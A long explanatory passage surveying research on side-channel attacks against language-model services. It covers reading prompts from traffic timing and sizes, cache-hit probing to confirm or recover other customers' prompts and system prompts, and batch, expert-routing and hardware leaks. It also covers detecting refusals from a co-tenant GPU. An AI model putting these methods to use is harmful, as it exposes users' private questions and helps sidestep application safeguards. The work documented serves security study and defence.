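The four tested systems differ in how they guess. REST looks up likely continuations in a store of earlier conversations. LADE reuses token sequences it collected during generation. BiLD uses a smaller model, and EAGLE predicts from the large model's internal features. Temperature sets how much randomness goes into a reply, so two replies to the same question differ more at higher temperatures.

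| System | Known questions, temperature 0.3 | Known questions, temperature 1.0 | Rephrased questions (best result) | Independent list of diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REST | 100% | 99.6% | 40% | 35–36% |
| BiLD | 95.2% | 63.6% | 20% | 23–25% |
| LADE | 91.6% | 61.2% | 18.8% | 23–25% |
| EAGLE | 77.6% | 24.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Guessing | 2% | 2% | 2% | 6% |

Accuracy fell sharply when the observer's questions differed from the patient's. In the rephrasing test, the observer had recorded replies to "For how long should you take zolpidem?" while the patient asked "How long is zolpidem typically prescribed for?". The classifier failed to recognise most questions reworded this way, even though their meaning was the same. It seems to have recognised known questions mainly by the timing patterns of particular answers, which a small change in the question's wording can alter.

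For the last column, the researchers trained the classifier on questions about the symptoms of 50 common diseases, which GPT-4o had listed without reference to the patients' questions. They counted a guess as correct if another language model judged that the disease it named had symptoms similar to those of the true one. This is an easier standard than naming the exact question, which probably explains why BiLD and LADE scored higher here than on the rephrased questions. A correct guess also reveals less, since it may name a different disease with similar symptoms.

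Still, all of these scores are well above chance. Wei and colleagues also ran the known-questions test with 50 questions that all began "What are the symptoms of". The classifier did about as well as it did on questions of varied form, so the opening words can't account for the result. The test does not cover patients who ask a question outside the list, which the classifier would still match to one of its 50.

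### How much does timing reveal by itself?

Wei and colleagues also compared message sizes with arrival times directly. They put a server running vLLM with EAGLE more than 1,500 miles from the user and tried to recognise the 50 known questions:

| Signal | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Message sizes | 77.6% | 24.0% |
| Arrival times | 14.4% | 4.8% |
| Arrival times with simulated heavy load | 6.4% | 2.8% |

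At the higher temperature, arrival times under load were barely better than guessing. The comparison favors sizes somewhat more than a test on a real busy server would. The researchers simulated load by adding variation to the time per step, and they report identical accuracy for sizes with and without this variation. But their method for sizes adds up messages that arrive close together, so long enough delays could disturb it too.

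Timing did better in the Whisper Leak experiment, where the observer only had to recognise one topic. Across the 28 models that McDonald and Bar Or tested, the mean AUPRC was 71% for timing alone and 89% for sizes alone, with the same type of neural network used for both. (Their row of averages gives 97% for sizes, which doesn't match the figures for the individual models.) Random guessing would score about 46%. The best timing-only score was 85.4%, for GPT-4.1 nano on Microsoft's cloud. The timing scores don't separate rhythm from length, since a record of the gaps between messages also shows how many messages the reply contained.

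In the benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues, timing was slightly more informative than message size. For replies to unseen prompts, timing alone identified the type of prompt, out of six, with 55.4% accuracy, compared with 49.1% for message sizes and 16.7% for guessing. Replies to mathematical and coding prompts generally had longer gaps. Timing alone also identified the model, out of ten, with 66.5% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

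The results probably differ because Pouryousef and colleagues ran the models and recorded the traffic on their own server, where the internet and other customers added little variation to the timing. Typical gaps between messages ranged from about 19 to 52 milliseconds, depending on the model. A random delay of 20 milliseconds is negligible in a reply that lasts 12 seconds, but it is about as long as the shortest of these gaps. Network noise therefore disrupts the rhythm of a reply much more than its duration. The benchmark also contains only 60 different prompts, ten of each type, which is a small sample of what people ask.

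Timing patterns can also go out of date. Carlini and Nasr trained classifiers on one day and tested them over the following month. Accuracy stayed high for two Claude 3 models and declined gradually for GPT-4 Turbo. For GPT-3.5 it stayed high for about a month and then dropped suddenly to chance, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. An observer would have had to record new examples and retrain the classifier, and might not have known that the old one had stopped working.

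## What can one customer learn from a cache shared with others?

A customer sees only the replies to their own requests. But if a service shares one prefix cache among all its customers, the delay before each reply begins depends partly on what other customers have recently sent.

### Why a familiar opening gets a faster reply

A prefix cache only matches an unbroken run of tokens from the start of the prompt, because a token's keys and values depend on every token before it. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "How do you do?", where the two "do"s have different keys and values because different words come before them. If a prompt begins with an extra word, the server must recompute the keys and values for everything after it.

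Loading a token's stored keys and values is much faster than computing them. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters on one A100 graphics processor takes at least 0.045 milliseconds to compute them and about 0.00035 milliseconds to load them.

Suppose Ana pastes a public museum guide of 2,000 tokens into a chatbot and adds a 20-token question about opening hours. Nobody has sent the guide recently, so the model processes all 2,020 tokens, which takes about 91 milliseconds. Two minutes later, Ben pastes in the same guide with a different 20-token question. The server loads the cached results for the guide and the model processes only the question, which takes about 1.6 milliseconds in total. If the network and the queue add 100 milliseconds to each request, Ana's reply begins after about 191 milliseconds and Ben's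 after about 102.

If Ben knows how long the service usually takes with a prompt of this length, he can conclude that someone else recently sent the guide. He doesn't learn who it was or what they asked. He also gets only one clean measurement, because his own request stores the guide in the cache, so a second attempt would be fast whether or not anyone else had sent it.

The time saved grows with the length of the match. A single matching token saves less than 0.05 milliseconds on this model, and ordinary variation in network delay easily hides that. It is therefore much easier to confirm that someone sent a long document you already have than to work out an unknown text word by word.

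### How many providers shared a cache between customers?

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. Each test compared two sets of 250 response times. For one set, an account sent strings of random letters that nobody could have sent before. For the other, it sent strings that began like ones another account had just sent. If the service did no caching between the two accounts (the null hypothesis), both sets of times would come from the same distribution. The researchers used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which takes the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and gives the probability of a gap that large arising by chance. They reported caching only if this probability was below one in 100 million. They ran the test within one account, then between accounts in the same organisation, then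 between unrelated accounts, to find out how widely each service shared its cache.

They detected caching at eight providers and sharing between unrelated customers at seven. Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity and Replicate shared caches this way for an open chat model. OpenAI and Microsoft Azure did so only for an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. The chat models tested at OpenAI and Anthropic shared caches only within an organisation, as both companies' documentation said. The abstract's phrase "seven API providers, including OpenAI" is accurate because of the embedding model, not OpenAI's chat models.

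Individual measurements were less conclusive than the test as a whole. For most services, the average precision (equivalent to AUPRC) in distinguishing likely hits from misses was around 0.8, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It was fairly stable for prompts longer than about 1,000 tokens and fell towards chance for short ones. The audit could also miss caching. DeepSeek's response times showed no significant difference, even though its own token counts confirmed that it was reusing prompts.

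Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out.

The largest providers now publish their policies on cache sharing. OpenAI says in its guide to prompt caching that organisations do not share caches. According to *Prompt caching*, Anthropic has the same rule and also separates caches between workspaces within an organisation, though not on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. Microsoft's *prompt caching* page rules out sharing between Azure subscriptions.

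OpenAI and Anthropic also set a minimum length for caching: 1,024 tokens for OpenAI's recent models and 512 for Anthropic's newest. A short question on its own is therefore never cached. This protects few users of applications that put long instructions before the question.

### Strangers behind one account

These rules don't separate the users of an application that sends all its requests through the developer's single account. Song, Pang and colleagues built such an application, a document summariser that ran on DeepSeek's commercial service. One user uploaded documents, and another, who had copies of 200 possible documents, tried to tell which ones the first had uploaded. The researchers report 89% accuracy with a false-positive rate of 5%. The timing difference was clear here but not in the audit, probably because these documents were 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long, while the audit's prompts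 had 5,000 tokens. This method doesn't reveal the contents of an unknown document, but knowing that a law firm has just summarised a particular company's accounts could still be valuable.

Relays create the same problem on a larger scale. A relay gives customers access to many providers' models through one account, and it often sends their requests to the providers under its own shared keys. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) examined five open-source relay programs. By default, none gave each customer a separate key at the provider. When two customers shared a key, text that one had sent produced cache hits for the other in all five programs, with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

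The team then tested OpenRouter, a large commercial relay, using 28 labels under which it offered popular proprietary chat models in the summer of 2026:

| Result | Labels |
|---|---|
| Cache hits between separate accounts on at least one route | 12 |
| No hits between accounts on the tested route | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 11 |
| Not tested | 4 |

The 12 labels carried 33.7% of the traffic to the sampled models and 7.1% of all OpenRouter traffic. These figures don't estimate how many requests were exposed, because a label counts as positive if even one of its routes was exposed. On one route, the team compared OpenRouter's shared keys with keys that each customer supplied. Cache hits crossed between accounts in all five tests with the shared keys and in none of the five with customers' own keys. The hits on that route therefore crossed because of the shared key, not because the provider shared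 a cache among all its customers.

Sun and colleagues relied mainly on the cached-token counts in the providers' usage reports, not on timing. Making cache hits as slow as misses would not hide these counts.

A relay can't easily fix the problem by opening more accounts. Sun and colleagues found that OpenAI doesn't sell extra organisations on a self-service basis and that Anthropic limits an organisation to 100 workspaces, so a relay with thousands of customers has to put some of them in the same organisation or workspace. OpenAI's guide recommends that application developers give each customer's requests a separate cache key, partly to prevent "cache-hit probing".

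### How much unknown text can a stranger recover?

So far the fellow customer has only confirmed a text they already had. In three studies, researchers tested guesses against the cache to try to recover text that the observer didn't have. They worked mainly on servers they ran themselves.

Song, Pang and colleagues tried to recover system prompts, the fixed instructions that an application puts before every user's message. With a single measurement over a local network, they detected 88% of one-token matches and wrongly flagged 10% of non-matches. Combining ten measurements improved these rates to 99% and 0.3%. They report recovering tokens with 89.0% accuracy, using 111 queries per recovered token.

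Among 200 system prompts, the method recovered an average of 11.6 tokens from the 100 on which it did best, and at most 81 from any prompt. The 89% figure therefore shouldn't be read as the share of each prompt recovered. The text has to match from the start and one missing token ends the attempt, so small error rates add up quickly. If each token had an independent 89% chance of success, the chance of getting 12 in a row would be 25%, and 50 in a row 0.3%. The guesses also came from a model trained on system prompts from the same collection, which a real observer might not have.

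Wu and colleagues used the order in which the server answered requests. The open-source engine SGLang has a scheduling policy that serves the waiting request with the longest cached opening first, since this saves the most work. An attacker can therefore tell from the order of replies which request best matched the cache, without measuring time precisely. The attack needs this policy, but the ten schedulers that Sun and Xiao examined all admit requests in order of arrival by default.

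The paper, which calls the attack PromptPeek, reports success rates of 95% when the observer knew nothing about the prompt and 99% when they knew the template and only needed what the user had filled in. Both figures include partial recoveries. Counting only complete ones gives:

| Kind of prompt | Whole prompt, nothing known | User's input, template known |
|---|---|---|
| Template with blanks to fill in | 31% | 94% |
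| Role for the model to play, then a request | 78% | 99% |
| Instruction followed by a text | 90% | 99.7% |

These rates are high, but only one other person was using the server. In a separate test, the recovered text did not get much shorter until there were about 200 users, each sending one request every four and a half minutes, or less than one request per second in total. With more traffic than that, ordinary requests pushed the stored text out of memory too soon. A commercial service is much busier and has many machines. According to OpenAI's guide, each cached entry is on an individual machine, so a guess that reaches a different machine will not match it.

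The number of requests needed depended heavily on how predictable the text was. More than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses. But in a question about the Frankish Kingdom, the token "Frank" took 4,093 requests without background knowledge and 24 with it. In another test, 1,200 requests were not enough to find the first token of a sentence in Turkish. For a fitness template with blanks for gender, age, weight and height, 60 requests were enough to recover all four answers. The words that take few requests to recover are mostly ones that anyone could have guessed. Names and unusual details take many more, unless a template limits what they could be.

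The number of guesses needed to recover a prompt also depends heavily on how finely the engine matches prompts. Suppose there are ten plausible choices for each token. If the engine confirms each token separately, 16 unknown tokens take at most 16 × 10 = 160 guesses. If it matches only whole blocks of 16 tokens, as vLLM does, a guess reveals nothing until all 16 are right, and there are 10¹⁶ combinations. OpenAI's recent models and Anthropic's models match only at set points, such as the end of a message or a place that the developer has marked. A guess would have to be correct to the end of the message, which is realistic for a filled-in form but hardly for a paragraph in someone's own words.

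*InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested the form case on vLLM, using a medical template that the observer knew. With limits on time, memory and request rate, the best method for identifying the disease succeeded 62% of the time, and the best method for recovering the patient's whole input succeeded 12.5% of the time. These are different methods, though people tend to quote the two figures together. The method that reached 62% recovered only 9.5% of whole inputs. Without the limits, it recovered 49%, but needed an average of about half a million attempts per patient.

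On commercial services, Gu and colleagues could not reliably detect one additional cached token and gave up on recovering prompts. They didn't rule it out, and Sun and colleagues later managed a limited version, recovering an eight-word secret through a commercial relay on a route whose usage reports were precise to a single token. The secret was artificial, with each word chosen from the same four, so there were 65,536 possibilities. The experiment took 258 requests, about half of them for a control run. When the team allowed eight choices per word, both attempts had to stop because a request missed the cache. They calculate that the same method would need 98,370 requests with 2,048 choices per word.

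### Caches that match by meaning

Some applications have a semantic cache, which stores earlier questions with their replies. When a new question arrives, the software turns it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares it with the stored questions. If one is similar enough, the user gets the stored reply and the model doesn't run. "Recommend a comedy movie" could get the reply to "give me suggestions for a comedy movie", although an exact-prefix cache would find no match.

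This makes a semantic cache easier to test but less exact. A hit takes milliseconds and a miss can take several seconds, and Zheng and colleagues distinguished the two with 100% accuracy. The observer needs only the gist of the earlier question. But a hit shows only that the software classed the two questions as similar, not that they were the same. The observer also receives a reply written for someone else, which could contain details that timing alone would not reveal.

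Song, Pang and colleagues tested whether an observer could learn that a named person had a particular medical condition. Another user asked for help planning a meeting about the person's treatment, in varying words. With up to five attempts, the observer detected 95.4% of these requests. The paper gives an average false-positive rate of 5.6%, but the rate depended heavily on what the other user had actually asked:

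| Other user's request | Share that the observer took for the target |
|---|---|
| Right name, right condition | 95.4% |
| Right name, different condition | 15.2% |
| Different name, right condition | 6.2% |
| Unrelated | 0.5% |

The average is low because half of the non-matching requests in the test were unrelated. If the observer already knows that the person is ill and wants to tell heart disease from diabetes, the relevant error rate is 15.2%. If there were a thousand unrelated requests for each matching one, even a 0.5% error rate would produce about five false matches for every true one.

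Zheng and colleagues tried to find the subject of questions that people had asked a legal advice service. They counted an attempt as successful if it found a question with a similar meaning, even if the wording differed. Success rates across 13 areas of law ranged from 43% for infringement to 100% for traffic accidents, and the rate for criminal defence was 93%. Judging by the percentages, each area probably had about 30 test questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

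Both studies used GPTCache, an open-source program, on systems the researchers had set up. They show what can happen when a developer shares a semantic cache among users, but not how many developers do so. The providers' policies on prefix caches don't show this either, since a developer can add a semantic cache to the application without involving the provider.

### Which safety-relevant text is exposed?

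A cache hit can show that someone sent a sensitive text, but not whether the model refused or whether anyone flagged the conversation. The risk depends on the kind of text.

A shared cache makes it easy to check whether a supposedly leaked system prompt with safety rules is genuine, because the application sends the prompt with every request and it is nearly always in the cache. The person checking would have to share a cache with the application and be able to send text without the system prompt in front of it, as the users in the Early Bird test could. Recovering unknown rules in full looks unlikely on present evidence, because the method typically stopped after about a dozen tokens. Song, Pang and colleagues warn that exposed instructions could help people get around an application's safeguards. A cache hit on the system prompt reveals nothing about any individual user, because everyone's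 requests begin with it.

Sensitive questions that follow a template are the most exposed. If a health application turns a form into a prompt, every user of the application can learn the wording, and only a few fields are unknown, each with a limited number of likely answers. The application also adds its own instructions to the observer's requests automatically, so a secret system prompt doesn't prevent the attack. The observer doesn't learn whose answers they are unless the form includes a name, which Zheng and colleagues consider a serious limit on the practical value of their attack. This limit is weaker when few people share the cache. If only one small clinic uses the application, knowing that someone asked about HIV treatment this morning may be enough to identify the patient.

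A confession in someone's own words is the hardest kind of prompt to recover from an exact-prefix cache. The observer would have to guess every word in order, with no template to narrow the choice, and would usually have to finish before the entry expires. At Anthropic, by default, that can be as soon as five minutes after the entry was last used. If the confession comes late in a conversation, the observer also has to match all the earlier messages. These obstacles give little protection with a semantic cache. Someone who suspects that a colleague has asked the company's legal assistant about embezzlement can check without knowing how the colleague phrased the question.

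## What leaks when requests share a batch or the model uses only part of itself?

A prefix cache links requests that may arrive minutes apart. Batching links requests more closely, because the engine processes different customers' tokens in the same pass through the model. In an ordinary model, this should reveal nothing about what anyone wrote. The exceptions come mostly from techniques that save computation by treating tokens differently depending on their content.

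### Why a neighbour shouldn't change your answer

A dense model uses all its weights for every token and applies the same operations to every token in a batch. The computation for a token can use earlier tokens from the same request but never tokens from another customer's request, so one input's computations cannot affect another's, as Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) state in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*.

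Requests in the same batch can still affect each other's speed, since they all wait for the same step to finish. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which a server produced a total of 845 tokens per second for ten ordinary requests. When an eleventh request required exactly reproducible output, the whole batch switched to slower calculations and the total fell to about 415. A customer who notices such a slowdown learns that the server's workload is heavier, but not who sent the other requests or what they are about.

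Other requests in the batch can also change an answer slightly through rounding. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and so does adding 0.4 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that GPU programs split their sums differently for different batch sizes, so the same prompt can produce different replies. This rounding depends on how much work is in the batch, not on what other customers wrote, so at most it reveals how busy the server is.

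Engineers can remove this effect by fixing the order of the sums. DeepSeek did so throughout its V4 model, with little loss of speed according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). *LLM-42*, however, argues that the method slows every request, including those that don't need reproducible output.

### When the whole batch shares a rounding scale

One common speed-up does let text affect a neighbour's answer in a dense model. Quantization stores numbers with fewer digits to save memory and time. With 8 bits, there are 256 possible values, and the engine has to decide how to space them. If it sets the spacing from the largest and smallest numbers in the whole batch, then

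step size = (largest − smallest) / 255

If one customer's numbers run from −1 to 1, the rounding step is about 0.008. If another customer's text in the same batch produces numbers from −10 to 10, the step for both becomes about 0.08. The first customer's numbers are then rounded ten times more coarsely, which slightly changes the model's next-token probabilities for that customer.

In *Quantamination*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used these changes to recover tokens from another request in the same batch with 99.6% to 100% accuracy. The models had only 1 million to 135 million parameters, and each batch held only two requests. The accuracy figures exclude attempts that didn't finish within four hours. With Wikipedia text, 88 and 96 of 100 attempts finished for the two general-purpose models, but only 12 did for a model trained on children's stories.

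The observer has to know the model and see its token probabilities, which some services provide. A live service also adds noise. When the researchers sent one prompt 20 times to a Llama model through OpenRouter, using the setting that should remove randomness, the probabilities varied from run to run. The researchers did not show that the method works under those conditions.

Foerster and colleagues found this weakness in widely used software. vLLM used a shared scale by default in one of its 8-bit modes, and SGLang offered it as an option. Calculating a separate scale for each token removes this leak, and many engines already do this because it is more accurate and can be faster.

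### Mixture-of-experts models and the shared capacity limit

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with sets of smaller sub-networks, called experts. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token, and only a few of them process that token. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for example, has 64 experts in each such layer and uses six per token. This design lets a model be large without using all its weights for each token.

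Problems arise if each expert can take only a limited number of tokens from the batch. In a scheme called expert-choice routing, each expert accepts the tokens with the highest scores until it is full. Its capacity is

capacity = tokens in the batch × average experts per token / number of experts

With 32 requests of 40 tokens each, eight experts and an average of one expert per token, each expert takes 32 × 40 × 1 / 8 = 160 tokens.

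Suppose an expert has room for three tokens. Ana's two tokens score 0.9 and 0.6, and Ben's score 0.8 and 0.5. The expert processes the three highest-scoring tokens and leaves out Ben's second, which continues to the next layer without that expert's processing. If Ana had replaced her second token with one that scored only 0.4, the expert would have processed Ben's second token. Ben's output therefore depends slightly on what Ana wrote.

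Yona and colleagues showed in 2024 that an observer could use this dependence to recover another user's text, and they recovered 996 of 1,000 secret messages. Each message was a single common English word, which the model processed letter by letter, so each token had only 27 possibilities. The team used the first two blocks of Mixtral, an open model, and replaced its normal routing with expert choice. The method depends on exact ties between tokens, so they also rounded some of the model's numbers to make ties more likely.

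The method also requires the observer to have a full copy of the model and control where each request goes in the batch. The other user's message must repeatedly appear in the same batch as the observer's requests. An ordinary customer of a commercial service can't arrange any of this, except perhaps getting a copy of the model if it is open.

The attack also requires a lot of computation, because to interpret the output the observer has to consider every combination of experts that might have processed a token. The number of combinations is 2 to the power of layers × experts, which is 2¹⁶, or 65,536, for two layers of eight experts and 2²⁵⁶ for all 32 layers of Mixtral. Yona and colleagues called the attacker's assumed capabilities unrealistic and the attack infeasible against real systems at the time, though they expected later work to make it more practical.

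Nobody has publicly identified a deployed service that meets all these conditions, and the routing rule alone makes one unlikely. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) explains that expert choice suits text generation poorly because an expert can't compare a token with later ones that the model hasn't written yet. Modern language models usually send each token to its own highest-scoring experts regardless of the rest of the batch, according to *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The same paper warns that making different users' tokens compete for experts "risks information leakage". The usual method avoids this competition unless the engine adds a capacity limit, but many companies don't publish how their models route tokens.

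### The load on experts as a signal

Even if customers can't affect each other's answers, the model's choice of experts can reveal text to someone who observes the hardware. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, measured how much text can be recovered from these choices. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b picks four of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. Each layer has 35,960 possible combinations, and the model's vocabulary has about 201,000 tokens, so the choices across all the layers could easily distinguish most tokens. Given a complete record of the choices for 32-token passages, a trained decoder recovered 91.2% of the tokens. The study doesn't test how an outsider would get this record.

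*MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested that step. The observer is a co-tenant, who runs a program on the same machine as the model. While the model reads a prompt, the engine gathers the tokens for each expert and runs the experts one after another. An expert with more tokens takes longer or uses more of the processor, so the observer can estimate the expert load, which is the number of tokens each expert received. Prompts about different illnesses produce different loads, though the load doesn't show which tokens each expert received.

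Besides running on the same machine, the observer's program must share a core with the model if the model runs on a CPU. If the model runs on a GPU, the observer needs access to the performance counters, which measure how hard the chip is working. Operators can restrict that access. In both cases, the observer also needs training examples from the same model.

The researchers used synthetic patient records and trained a classifier to name the illness, out of 116. The table shows how often it was right when it had the exact load, recorded from inside the model:

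| Prompt | DeepSeek-V2-Lite (64 experts) | Qwen (60 experts) | TinyMixtral (4 experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short record, known template | 99.9% | 100% | 47.3% |
| Record in an unfamiliar template | 95.4% | 96.8% | 16.6% |
| Free text, about 50 tokens | 56.5% | 74.4% | 9.5% |
| Free text, about 150 tokens | 68.8% | 94.5% | 8.2% |
| Guessing | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

When Ding and colleagues used hardware measurements instead of the exact loads, accuracy for short records on DeepSeek-V2-Lite was still 99.8%. This figure, which appears in the paper's abstract, applies to a form whose wording the observer already knows. The free-text results come only from the exact loads, so they don't show how well a real co-tenant would do. A language model wrote the free text, and the test was again closed-world because every prompt concerned one of the 116 illnesses.

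The model processes one token at a time while writing its reply, so an observer who can tell which experts are active learns more about each token. The team recovered 92.8% of reply tokens from hardware measurements on an ordinary processor and 82.5% on a GPU. Running four other copies of the model on the same machine reduced the share of active experts that the observer identified from 99.2% to 81.8% on the processor and from 94.3% to 68.4% on the GPU.

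These were laboratory tests of fairly small models on single devices. Large services spread a model over many GPUs, a setup that Ding and colleagues leave to future work. Batching should also make it harder to distinguish the load from a single prompt, because each expert's count would then include tokens from several users' prompts.

### Skipping inactive neurons

Some engines save work at a finer level by skipping individual neurons. In certain models, most neurons output zero for any given token. These neurons add nothing to the result, so the engine doesn't need to read their weights from memory. The parts of memory it reads therefore depend on the token.

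*SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can reveal text to whoever controls the host machine. That person could normally read the text directly, but the study is about confidential virtual machines, which encrypt a customer's memory so that even the cloud operator can't read it. The operator still manages the memory and can learn which sections the virtual machine uses. Each user has a separate virtual machine, so no other customer's request is involved.

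The team tested five models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters on an Intel server, using PowerInfer, an engine that skips inactive neurons. By monitoring just 100 neurons in the first layer, they reconstructed prompts and replies with BLEU scores above 0.95 out of 1. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share. The monitoring slowed the model by 3.7% to 7.2%, which a customer might not notice.

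A reconstruction can have a high BLEU score and still get the most important word wrong. In one example from a run that monitored only 40 neurons, the only error was that "19 April 1984" became "19 April 2001". In a medical record, an error like that could matter more than all the correct words.

The observer also needs the model's weights, which is realistic for open models. Private fine-tuning gave only partial protection. When Jo and colleagues adapted the models with small add-ons unknown to the observer, the attack still scored at least 0.98 on four of the five with 200 monitored neurons, and 0.91 on the fifth with 400.

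The result depends much more on how the engine runs the model. When only the less active half of the neurons ran on the CPU, where the host could observe them, the score for OPT-6.7B fell to 0.03, though three other models still reached 1. Running everything on a GPU would stop this particular attack. Reading every neuron's weights would also stop it, but would give up a speed-up of up to two times. Two of the five models, Llama 2 and Gemma, have few zero outputs, so the researchers had to add a rule that treats small values as zero. The results for those two apply only to operators who make a similar change.

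### How much access does each observer need?

| Study | Access the observer needs | Result in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Yona and colleagues | Requests in the same batch, control of its order, repeated copies of the other user's message, a copy of the model | 996 of 1,000 single-word messages |
| Ding and colleagues | A program on the same machine, a shared core or GPU performance counters, training examples from the same model | Illness in 99.8% of short templated records; 82.5–92.8% of reply tokens |
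| Jo and colleagues | Control of the host machine, the model's weights | Prompts and replies with BLEU above 0.95 |

The first attack is probably the hardest of the three in practice because customers don't control how a service fills its batches, though the observer needs no access to the machine. The third observer needs the most access, but a cloud operator already controls the host. SparSEEty is the most relevant result for someone who pays for a confidential virtual machine because they don't trust the operator. MoEcho matters mainly to companies that run models on machines they share with strangers. None of the three studies recovered text from a commercial service's real customers.

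There appears to be no public study of whether batching reveals refusals or blocks. The host-memory study by Song and colleagues covers refusals, and other researchers have looked for harmful prompts in GPU telemetry, but both use hardware signals, not one request's effect on another in a batch. An observer who reconstructed a reply from expert choices or skipped neurons could presumably tell whether it was a refusal, though neither MoEcho nor SparSEEty measures this. If a filter blocks a prompt before it reaches the model, the prompt causes no expert or neuron activity in that model.

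## Can an outsider tell that a prompt was harmful or was refused?

Song and colleagues appear to have published the only direct test of whether an outsider can detect a refusal. Their observer is a co-tenant using a GPU in the same server as the model's GPU. Two other groups looked for harmful prompts instead, one in encrypted traffic and the other in records of GPU activity.

### Refusals inferred from shared memory

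If a model is too large for its GPU, the operator can keep some of its weights in the machine's main memory, which is called offloading. The GPU then exchanges data with main memory throughout the reply, which slows the co-tenant's reads. Song and colleagues attribute the slowdown mainly to address translation. Hardware has to look up the true location of each page of memory, and the lookup tables are also in main memory, so a GPU that uses many pages causes many extra reads. In tests with artificial traffic, the signal disappeared when the researchers switched translation off and returned when they switched it on again.

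On one machine, the co-tenant's reads took about 6 nanoseconds longer than the usual 872 while a real model was generating text. From this, the co-tenant could tell when the model was active, but not how many tokens it produced. On a second server, where the slowdown was larger, the co-tenant could also estimate each reply's length from how long the slowdown lasted.

When the researchers set the length of each reply in advance, the estimates put the replies in almost exactly the right order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99 (1 is perfect agreement). When the model could stop by itself, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. These figures exclude runs in which the co-tenant could not tell where one reply ended and the next began, which happened in three of the nine runs with the three larger models. On most models, a cruder measure of how busy the model was sorted replies into short,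 medium and long about as well.

To detect refusals, the co-tenant counts short replies as refusals and long ones as answers. How well this worked depended on the model:

| Model | Runs | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1 | 0.955 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 3 | 0.65 and 0.82; one run failed |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | Chance level; two runs failed |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 3 | No difference in duration to detect |

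The abstract's figure of "up to 0.955" comes from one run of a model far smaller than any leading chatbot, in which 42 of 44 guesses were correct. With so few guesses, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the average is 0.66 if the failed run is counted as guesswork.

The attack failed on the other two models for different reasons. Llama's answers took 90 to 120 seconds longer than its refusals, which should have made them easy to distinguish, but the co-tenant correctly separated one reply from the next in only one run, and in that run it did no better than chance at telling answers from refusals. Mistral refused only 2 of 22 prompts that broke the rules and answered the rest at full length, so a short reply was almost no evidence of whether it had refused.

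### Why a busy service is a poor target

The method needs a model that writes steadily to main memory. In tests with artificial traffic, Song and colleagues found no signal when traffic averaged less than about 2 gigabytes per second. Offloading a model's weights can produce enough traffic, but it slows the model. One offloaded model in the study produced about three tokens per second. At that speed, a ten-token refusal takes about 3 seconds and a 300-token answer takes about 100. On a service that takes 20 milliseconds per token, the same replies would take 0.2 and 6 seconds, so the difference to measure would be much smaller.

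The requests also had to arrive one at a time, at least a couple of seconds apart, because the co-tenant could not separate the replies when the gaps were a second or less. When the model handled two requests at once, the co-tenant detected only two periods of activity across 60 requests. The machine's memory also had to be busy with other work. A co-tenant can create that load itself, but an operator could notice the resources it uses.

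A standard serving system did not meet these conditions. The researchers ran vLLM with LMCache, a program that moves cached keys and values to main memory, in four configurations, including one that kept 48 requests running at a time. They measured detection by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen active period gets a higher score than a randomly chosen idle one. The AUROCs were 0.495 to 0.497, and guessing gives 0.5, so the co-tenant couldn't even tell whether the model was running.

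Song and colleagues suggest that the traffic was too intermittent. It peaked at 8.47 gigabytes per second but came in bursts of about 16 milliseconds with almost nothing in between. They could not separate the effects of the bursts and the low average rate. They also ran this test on a different machine from the one where offloaded models leaked, so hardware may explain part of the difference. Still, the result suggests that the risk is mostly to people who rent one GPU in a shared server and use it to serve a few users with a model too large for its memory.

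### The two defences

Song and colleagues tested two defences, and the more convincing one is to give tenants separate memory controllers. On a server with two processor sockets, traffic through the same controller slowed the co-tenant's reads by 336 nanoseconds, while traffic through the other controller slowed them by 0.3 nanoseconds. This defence requires a machine with more than one controller, and the operator has to keep each tenant's memory on its assigned controller. The researchers did not measure the overhead of these restrictions.

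The other defence, footprint flattening, makes the protected program touch the same amount of memory whatever it is doing. Without it, an observer could tell small workloads from large ones with a balanced accuracy of 0.96. Accuracy fell to 0.70 when the program padded its working set to 64 mebibytes, and to 0.47, no better than guessing, at 256 mebibytes. The observer retrained its detector after the defence was in place, which makes the result more credible.

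However, that test covered the size of artificial workloads, not the duration of replies. A refusal would still end sooner than an answer unless the padding traffic continued after the model had stopped, which the researchers did not test. They also have not measured the defence's effect on speed or energy use, and they avoid claiming that its overhead is low.

### How many alarms would be right?

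Suppose a service refuses 1 request in 1,000. A detector catches 95.5% of the refusals (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 95.5% of the other replies (its specificity). Out of 100,000 requests, it catches about 95 of the 100 refusals and raises about 4,500 false alarms, so

precision = 95.5 / (95.5 + 4,495.5) ≈ 2%

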